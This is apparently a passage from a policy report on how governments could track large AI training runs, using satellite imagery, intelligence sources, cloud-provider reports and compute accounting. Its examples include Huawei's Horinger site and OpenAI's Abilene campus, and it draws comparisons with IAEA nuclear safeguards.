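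Epoch identifies Huawei as the owner of the chips but doesn't name a user, and the images don't show whether the chips train models or serve them. The campus's future size is also unclear. One report mentions as many as 50 buildings in a second phase, but nobody has confirmed this.

Horinger also had fewer than 2% of the roughly 1.12 million H100-equivalents that China had from official channels alone at the end of 2025. Analysts who know Horinger well could still be missing most of the places where a Chinese company might train a frontier model.

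The most informative details about other Chinese sites have come from human sources. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said the chips were for inference and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. Epoch's forecast for Horinger's Building 6 implies that each of these chips has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would have roughly the same capacity as Horinger has today.

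Such accounts are often incomplete and hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a site where the developer Z.ai will train its models, but the information comes from one unnamed person, who didn't say who made the chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* covers the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Researchers from SemiAnalysis visited it in September and saw the power equipment in one hall, but its two tenants are described only as internet companies.

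### What intelligence agencies can add

Intelligence agencies can look for the same physical signs with better equipment, and can also obtain information that is not visible from outside. How well they do either for AI data centers is secret, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from the agencies' general abilities.

Intelligence agencies probably have sharper satellite images. In August 2019 President Trump published a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad from an intelligence briefing, and independent analysts judged its resolution to be around 10 centimetres or better. Epoch needs a resolution of about 30 centimetres to count fans. Finer images might help an agency identify a type of cooling unit or generator.

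More frequent images could help more. Epoch has seven sharp images of Horinger. Building 4 wasn't yet fully running in the one from 5 March 2026 but was by 12 May, so it could have become fully operational at any point in those ten weeks. An agency that photographed the site every few days could presumably narrow that to within a week if clouds didn't block the view. It could also search for new construction across a whole region. The Johns Hopkins dataset appears to come from SMART, a programme run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. But it covers heavy construction in general and is not evidence that any agency uses the software to find data centers.

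Intercepting a training run's data traffic is unlikely to reveal the run because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, chips exchange their results over a network inside the data center. Downloads and software updates do cross the outside network, but they are modest and irregular, and an operator can hide them among other traffic or disconnect the cluster. Messages between the people involved seem more promising, since an engineer's email could include the start date of a run and a supplier's invoice could include the number of chips. This last point is an inference from how companies work, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't test it.

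A human source could reveal who uses a site, whether they are training a model, and when the run began, which are the hardest questions for outsiders to answer. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and note that both have strong precedents. The reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai show that people with this knowledge sometimes talk, even to journalists. But an agency that relies on one person can be misled, and a developer can change its plans after the source reports them.

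Agencies can also place sensors near a suspected site to detect noise, electromagnetic emissions or vibration from its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since they have to be close by. Vibration sensors could be particularly useful for an underground data center, where a satellite may have little to photograph, although padding under the machinery could weaken the signal.

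### What the US government has said in public

Public US documents show that presidents have asked intelligence agencies to pay attention to AI, but reveal little about what the agencies have found. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, ordered a review of intelligence priorities to improve the detection of foreign threats to the American AI industry and its suppliers, which is a different task from tracking foreign training runs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to that task by calling on the agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also called on them to work with the Commerce Department on enforcing chip export controls.

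The unclassified Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly had a strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It didn't estimate how many AI chips China had or where they were. Intelligence budgets reveal even less, since the US government publishes the total but keeps nearly all the details secret.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House hearing that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Private estimates were about four times as high, possibly because his figure left out chips with foreign parts. It isn't public whether he relied on intelligence. The gap is a reason not to assume that officials have a much better count than outside researchers. When analysts at ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power, they hoped the US government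 had a credible secret estimate of its own, but published theirs in case it didn't.

### Legal limits at home

American agencies have much less freedom to investigate American companies, which own most of the world's AI computing. Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence collection since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about such companies only for listed purposes and under procedures the Attorney General has approved. Inside the country, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence to learn about a US person's domestic activities.

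To wiretap communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government also generally needs a court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Suspicion that OpenAI was about to start a large run at Abilene would not by itself meet that test. The FBI could seek an ordinary criminal warrant if it had evidence of a crime, such as chip smuggling, but starting a training run is not a crime.

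The order still lets agencies collect publicly available information and anything a company agrees to provide. They may also keep information from overhead reconnaissance that wasn't directed at specific US persons, so a survey of construction across Texas would be easier to justify than repeated photographs of one company's building. In practice, an agency studying a domestic site would work largely from the same permits and commercial images that Epoch uses.

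Under Defense Department procedures, a subsidiary incorporated in another country is not a US person, even if an American company wholly owns it. An agency could therefore have more legal freedom to investigate an American company's data center in Malaysia than the same company's data center in Ohio, although it would still have to protect any information it incidentally collected about the parent company.

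## Provider reports and outside observation compared

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is about the easiest subject for a US agency restricted to permits and commercial images. The companies that built the site, supplied its chips, own its computers and rent them have all discussed it in public, and analysts have photographed it throughout construction. If outsiders can't establish something about Abilene, they probably can't establish it about less famous sites.

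### Abilene from outside and inside

Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building came from six estimates between 139 and 190 MW, or about 1.1 to 1.5 GW for the whole campus. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, the difference of roughly 400 MW would support about 350,000 H100-equivalents, about seven times the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six buildings had 618 MW between them, or 103 MW of IT power each, the same figure that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* had assumed. This is weak support for the assumption, because Crusoe, the builder, had already published that number.

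The public learned about the site in roughly this order:

| Date | What outsiders could learn | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2024 | Land clearing for the first two buildings | Satellite images |
| About August 2024 | Plans for a 360 MW gas plant | Crusoe's permit application |
| During 2025 | 64,000 GB200 chips planned, then 400,000 | Press reports |
| 30 September 2025 | First phase "live" | Crusoe |
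| 12 March 2026 | A training run under way | OpenAI's chief executive |
| 22 April 2026 | 200 MW of IT power running, half of what analysts thought | Oracle |
| 29 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 trained at the site | OpenAI |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra trained there on more than 100,000 GPUs | OpenAI |
| 10 September 2026 | Six of eight buildings delivered | Oracle |

Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* relayed the first chip count early in 2025. That count was far too low, and the Financial Times later reported a figure more than six times as high.

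Forecasts of the opening dates were more accurate but still off by months. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the campus to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. That requires seven buildings at 147 MW each, and Epoch later counted only four running in July. The site probably passed 1 GW in November 2026, about four months later than forecast.

Epoch AI revised its estimate twice in 2026 because of Oracle's statements. It halved the estimate after Oracle's April post. In late July, images showed that the last four buildings had roofs but not whether anything inside them worked, so Epoch AI left its count at 509,000 H100-equivalents. After Oracle's September call, it raised the count by half, to 764,000, but it had to assume that "delivered to the customer" meant the chips were installed and ready.

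The last two buildings count as open only by extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked about as finished as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI then thought Building 3 had taken seven more months to open, so it assumed Building 8 would take the same time. It has since moved Building 3's opening from April to late May. The same reasoning would now put Building 8's opening in mid-November instead of at the start of November.

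Insiders have also corrected estimates for other sites. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 an industry expert explained which buildings at Meta's Prometheus campus held AI chips. Epoch had been counting the wrong ones, so it lowered its estimate of the finished campus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

At Abilene, three companies each hold part of the inside knowledge. Crusoe can read the site's meters and knows when it handed over each building. Oracle knows how many chips work and how many OpenAI has rented. Only OpenAI knows what it is training, which of those chips it is using and when the training began.

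Some of what they knew would have mattered to a government. The site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview relays. The outside record for those months shows two working buildings and 255,000 H100-equivalents from late December on, with no interruptions.

A site's user may also become harder to identify. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gave up its plan to expand at Abilene and that Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site, with the same builder. In a satellite image, the two sites could easily look like one campus with one tenant.

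### Question by question

The next table compares the two sources. It assumes that providers must report on every question listed, with the six-month horizon of the Commerce Department's draft rule on quarterly reporting and the 15-day deadline of its cloud proposal. No provider's report on a training run is public, so the ratings for reports are judgements about who would have the information.

| Question | Earliest notice from outside | Reliability from outside | Earliest notice in a report | Reliability of a report |
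|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the site? | One to two and a half years before the first computers | Good for announced sites, unknown for hidden ones | Six months before the owner acquires the cluster | Good, if the owner files |
| When does it open? | A year or more ahead | Often months out | Same filing | Better, if the rules define "open" |
| How much power does it have? | When the cooling goes in, or earlier from permits | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | Same filing | Close to exact |
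| Which chips, and how many? | Around delivery, or earlier from press reports | Sometimes wrong by a factor of two or more | Same filing | Close to exact, and inspectors can count them |
| Who uses them, and what share? | When a company says so | Poor | When the customer signs | Good, apart from front companies |
| Training or inference? | When the tenant says so | Poor | Before the run | Good from the developer, limited from the provider |
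| When does a run start, and how large is it? | Usually after the model's release | Poor: a threefold range for Astra | Up to six months ahead | Good from the developer; the provider can set a ceiling |
| Does it use several sites? | When the developer says so | Poor | Up to six months ahead | Good from the developer; each provider sees its own part |
| Is the customer foreign? | Rarely | Poor | Within 15 days of the deal | Depends on identity checks |

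Outside observers can get earlier warning than provider reports would give on the first few questions. At Abilene, free satellite images showed land clearing a year before the first racks arrived, while a company following the draft quarterly reporting rule could have waited another six months to mention the cluster. For the question about the tenant and those after it, a government would depend on the companies with or without a reporting law, which would mainly decide whether they had to answer.

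### What a cloud provider can and cannot see

A provider knows who its customer is and what share of a site the customer rents, because both are in the contract. Epoch AI often can't get this information. A provider also has payment details and login addresses, which are the main evidence that a customer is foreign.

Beyond that, its view gets worse quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI chips, starts from the records a provider already keeps: billing and metadata such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats these as the basis for checking any rule about training runs. They are enough to calculate a ceiling. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 GB200 GPUs for 90 days. At full speed they could perform:

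100,000 × 5e15 FLOP/s × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.9e27 FLOP

At a realistic utilization of 15% to 35%, the total would be about 6e26 to 1.4e27. But the bill would be the same whether that compute went to one training run or a thousand experiments.

To find out which it was, the provider would have to look at the work itself, which it has usually promised not to do. *Compute Monitoring*, a law review article, describes two barriers. The first is encryption, including "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps data unreadable to the machine's owner even while the chip is processing it. The second is the contract, which limits the provider's access to customer data.

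American constitutional law may add a third. If a provider inspected its customers' data only because the government wanted it to, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would then apply. *Compute Monitoring* also gives the counterargument that customers give up some of their claim to privacy when they hand information to a third party. A duty to report names, chip counts and dates probably carries less legal risk than a duty to inspect workloads, because it covers mostly the provider's own business records.

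Even modest checks on cloud customers have drawn criticism. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has argued that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). When the Commerce Department proposed its cloud rule, ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* asked how a provider was supposed to know that a customer intended to carry out a reportable run. Software can use a provider's metadata to distinguish training from other work, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

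A large run is even harder for providers to identify when it is split between them. If a developer performed 1.2e26 operations in equal halves at two providers, each would see 6e25, and neither would have a run of 1e26 to report. Developers sometimes split runs for ordinary reasons. The page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the model's training run needed more computing than any one cluster had available. To estimate the run's full size, an outside observer would have had to watch all the clusters and know that they were working together.

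GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* proposes a partial remedy that covers foreign customers. Twice a year, cloud companies would tell the government how much computing customers in each region had contracted, including amounts below the threshold. A region whose customers suddenly bought many medium-sized contracts would stand out. But the totals would arrive after many runs had finished, and only the developer could say which contracts belonged together. Provider reports are therefore most useful alongside developer reports, because the chip-hours a provider records limit what the developer can plausibly claim.

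### Two things outsiders might have noticed

GPT-5 is a good test of whether capacity predicts training. OpenAI's total power capacity roughly tripled during 2025, and it released the model that August. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much computing as the one before. Had GPT-5 continued the pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 1e27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

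GPT-5's training run seems to have been smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reached this conclusion seven weeks after GPT-5's release, but acknowledged that the exact numbers were uncertain. It argues that new reinforcement-learning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. It adds that these methods were hard to apply quickly to a very large model, and that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

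OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So OpenAI did have more capacity, but little of the increase went into GPT-5's final training run. Epoch based its argument on training methods, spending and the market, not images of data centers. An analyst who had only counted buildings would have expected much of the new capacity to go into that run.

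The same article predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computing than GPT-4.5. A year later, Axios reported that OpenAI had described Astra as its largest run ever, which suggests the prediction was right. People who understand the industry can sometimes guess well about training runs, but a government would have had to wait for OpenAI to confirm this guess.

A reporting rule might not have caught GPT-5 either. With a tenfold reduction in compute, a developer could use about 5e25 operations, which is below the American threshold, to match a model that took 5e26. The rule would also have to define "training compute" carefully. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. Two honest developers could answer differently and report very different totals.

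The second test is the reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI put on hold after the Hugging Face break-in and restarted on 28 August 2026. The company announced in August that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the hold based on the company's statement. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 1 September.

No outsider is publicly known to have detected the hold. Between the July incident and the restart, Epoch AI added one entry to its record of Abilene, about roofs and unfinished interiors. Measuring heat or total power might not have helped much, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, which could have kept many of the same chips busy. OpenAI hasn't said where the large run was located, so an observer wouldn't have known which site to watch.

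OpenAI's own account doesn't make clear when the run began. In August it described the run as one it was planning, which suggests that it hadn't begun, but in September it wrote about restarting a run that it had "previously paused". A compulsory report that included the start date could have settled this.

But the quarterly draft might not have revealed the hold in time. A company that filed on 15 July would next have filed on 15 October, and both the pause and the restart could have fallen in between. To follow such an incident, officials would need notice within days of a large run starting, stopping or resuming.

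### A reportable run on 10,000 chips

Both tests involve a large, well-known company. A small site near the limit of what satellites can reliably pick out raises a different problem, because it could still carry out a run large enough to report. For 10,000 H100-equivalents at 35% utilization, the run-duration formula gives:

1e26 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 1.98e15 FLOP/s × 0.35) ≈ 14.4 million seconds ≈ 167 days

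The result depends heavily on utilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes 50% utilization when estimating training costs, which would shorten the run to 117 days. At 15%, the run would take 390 days, but runs longer than nine months stop making economic sense. To finish within nine months, the developer would need at least 21%, which is well within the normal range.

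With current hardware, the site would be small. About 4,000 GB200 GPUs provide 10,000 H100-equivalents, fill 55 racks and need roughly 8 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the whole facility would cost a little over $300 million, about 0.3% of what Google spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, the site would need only about 4.5 MW, less than any data center Clymer's classifier is known to have recognised.

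Reporting rules could also cover the training run but not the site. The site's computers would reach only a fifth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, so the owner would not have had to report them. The site would also fall far below the 50 MW threshold in the House bill on data centers. The developer, however, would be planning more than 1e26 operations and would have had to report the run. If it failed to do so, there would be no provider's report to reveal the omission.

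Such a run would be small by the standards of late 2026, using a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. A company racing its competitors would be unlikely to wait half a year for it. The calculation matters more for a developer that values secrecy over speed, or for a rule with a lower threshold. The same site would reach the EU's threshold of 1e25 operations in only 17 days.

A company that already owns a large campus would find it easier to hide a training run among its other work than to hide a data center. Ten thousand H100-equivalents are about 1% of Abilene's computing capacity, and a job of that size could run there for 167 days without changing anything visible from outside.

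### Checking reports from outside

A company that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of its report or describe it falsely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks for an inspector: confirming that the declared uses of computing are what the company claims, and making sure that there are no undeclared uses, at known data centers or hidden ones. Outside evidence helps most with finding hidden sites and estimating the size of known ones.

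The simplest check is to compare a provider's list of sites with what analysts have found. Finding a large building with rows of chillers that no provider has listed would justify a letter to its owner. Analysts can also use images to check a declared size. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a second-hand news item, reports that Musk announced Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW when Epoch's satellite image showed cooling for only about 350 MW. Allowing for Epoch's usual error, the true figure would have been between 250 and 490 MW, which is far enough below 1 GW to challenge the claim.

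Here the owner had overstated the site, which companies talking to investors have reason to do. A company trying to avoid a reporting threshold would understate it. The same method should work in that case, because the site would have noticeably more cooling than the declared computing needs. But excess cooling alone is not enough reason to act, since Google's Omaha buildings appear to have more than twice the cooling their computers need.

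A government could also add up the chips in all the reports and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales. Nvidia made a similar comparison when it looked for the GPUs that Megaspeed had imported and found about 50,000 fewer than expected. Public estimates are too rough to reveal a small gap. For example, 10,000 H100-equivalents are 0.05% of the world total at the end of 2025, and Epoch once had to correct a double count of 5%. To find a gap that small, the government would need the manufacturers to report serial numbers and buyers.

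Power meters can help check a company's claims about what its chips are doing. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site owner who declares an inference workload and tries to hide a training run inside it. Their detector caught most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise they found, about one run in seven went undetected for a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more computing. On the 10,000-chip site, that would lengthen the training run from 167 days to 322, past the nine-month limit. The result still needs testing at a real data center.

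Inspectors can go further. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they could count chips and install cameras immediately, without new technology. They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of everything its chips do and uses it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Inspectors check the register by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

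Ruling out a training run of 1e26 operations is much easier at small sites. At 35% utilization, such a run takes about 40 million H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 216 million hours in a 90-day quarter, so its owner would have to account for about 81% of them to rule out the run. Abilene has 2.2 billion hours in the same period. Its operators would have to account for more than 98% of them, and broken chips, restarts and idle time could easily use up the remaining 2%. Operators of the largest campuses would therefore have to account for downtime as carefully as work.

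### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear safeguards similarly combine declarations with independent checks. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count, weigh and sample that material. For decades the inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material.

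In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places. The agency's analysts also compare the declarations with satellite images and published information.

North Korea's case shows how declarations, samples and satellite images work together. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples pointed to more than one operation, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like undeclared waste stores. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine the sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations. The samples mattered because inspectors could compare them with the declaration, but the samples never established how much plutonium the country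 had made.

Baker and colleagues draw on this tradition when they note that other parties could take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. For AI, that would make an unexplained building useful evidence even if no image could show what was inside, provided the government had a right to ask about it. Scher and colleagues take the same approach in their proposed treaty, which would use mandatory reports, open-source intelligence, power monitoring and surprise inspections to help locate chips, and would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

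The analogy has a serious weakness because plutonium carries physical traces of how it was made, while an AI chip keeps no comparable record of its past work unless something logs it. Those traces allowed the IAEA to question an event two years after it happened. A government that wants to check a training run afterwards has to arrange for records before the run starts. Chips could keep the logs themselves, but Baker and colleagues warn that this approach still has unsolved technical problems and that an untrustworthy supplier could undermine it.

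### Does a government need reports at all?

One can reasonably argue for relying on open-source tracking alone. Most frontier runs take place at sites too large to hide easily, and images and permits can reveal those sites a year or more before they open. This tracking requires no law and works on foreign sites whose owners would never file a report. Anyone can check the results, whereas American reports would have been confidential. The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite imagery as a way to independently verify what companies announce.

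Reports also carry risks that images don't. A government file on who is training what, and where, would be valuable to a spy or a competitor. Baker and colleagues favour verification but accept that, without safeguards, it could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Companies already volunteer so much information, including the delay to Astra that Axios reported, that a sceptic could question how much a compulsory report would add.

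Abilene weakens this argument because much of the open-source record there came from the companies. Without announcements by OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe, the public would know only about land clearing, a gas plant and two press reports that disagreed about the number of chips, and would have no facts about training. For questions about use, the open-source record is closer to voluntary reporting, with each company choosing what to disclose and when, than to independent observation.

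Designers of verification schemes mostly give outside observation a supporting role. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" mechanisms that could supplement their six main methods, which range from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. They are concerned with states determined to cheat, a harder case than an American company with shareholders and a public campus. They may undervalue how useful images and permits can be for monitoring such a company.

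Trusting reports alone would also be a mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can't find hidden facilities, a control regime covers only the computing that its members choose to show. That criticism applies to any reporting law, and requiring more detail wouldn't fix it. Providers also have less to gain from a false filing when they know analysts are photographing their sites and counting their chips.

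How much a government needs reports from compute providers depends on what it wants to do. If it only wants to know which companies will soon be able to train much larger models, open sources are probably good enough for American sites and may be all it has for foreign ones. If it wants to ask about a model's safety tests before training ends, it has to know that a run has begun, and outsiders have not shown that they can detect this. The argument that reporting is too burdensome is weak for that second purpose, because the Commerce Department expected its quarterly reporting rule to take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two or three employees.
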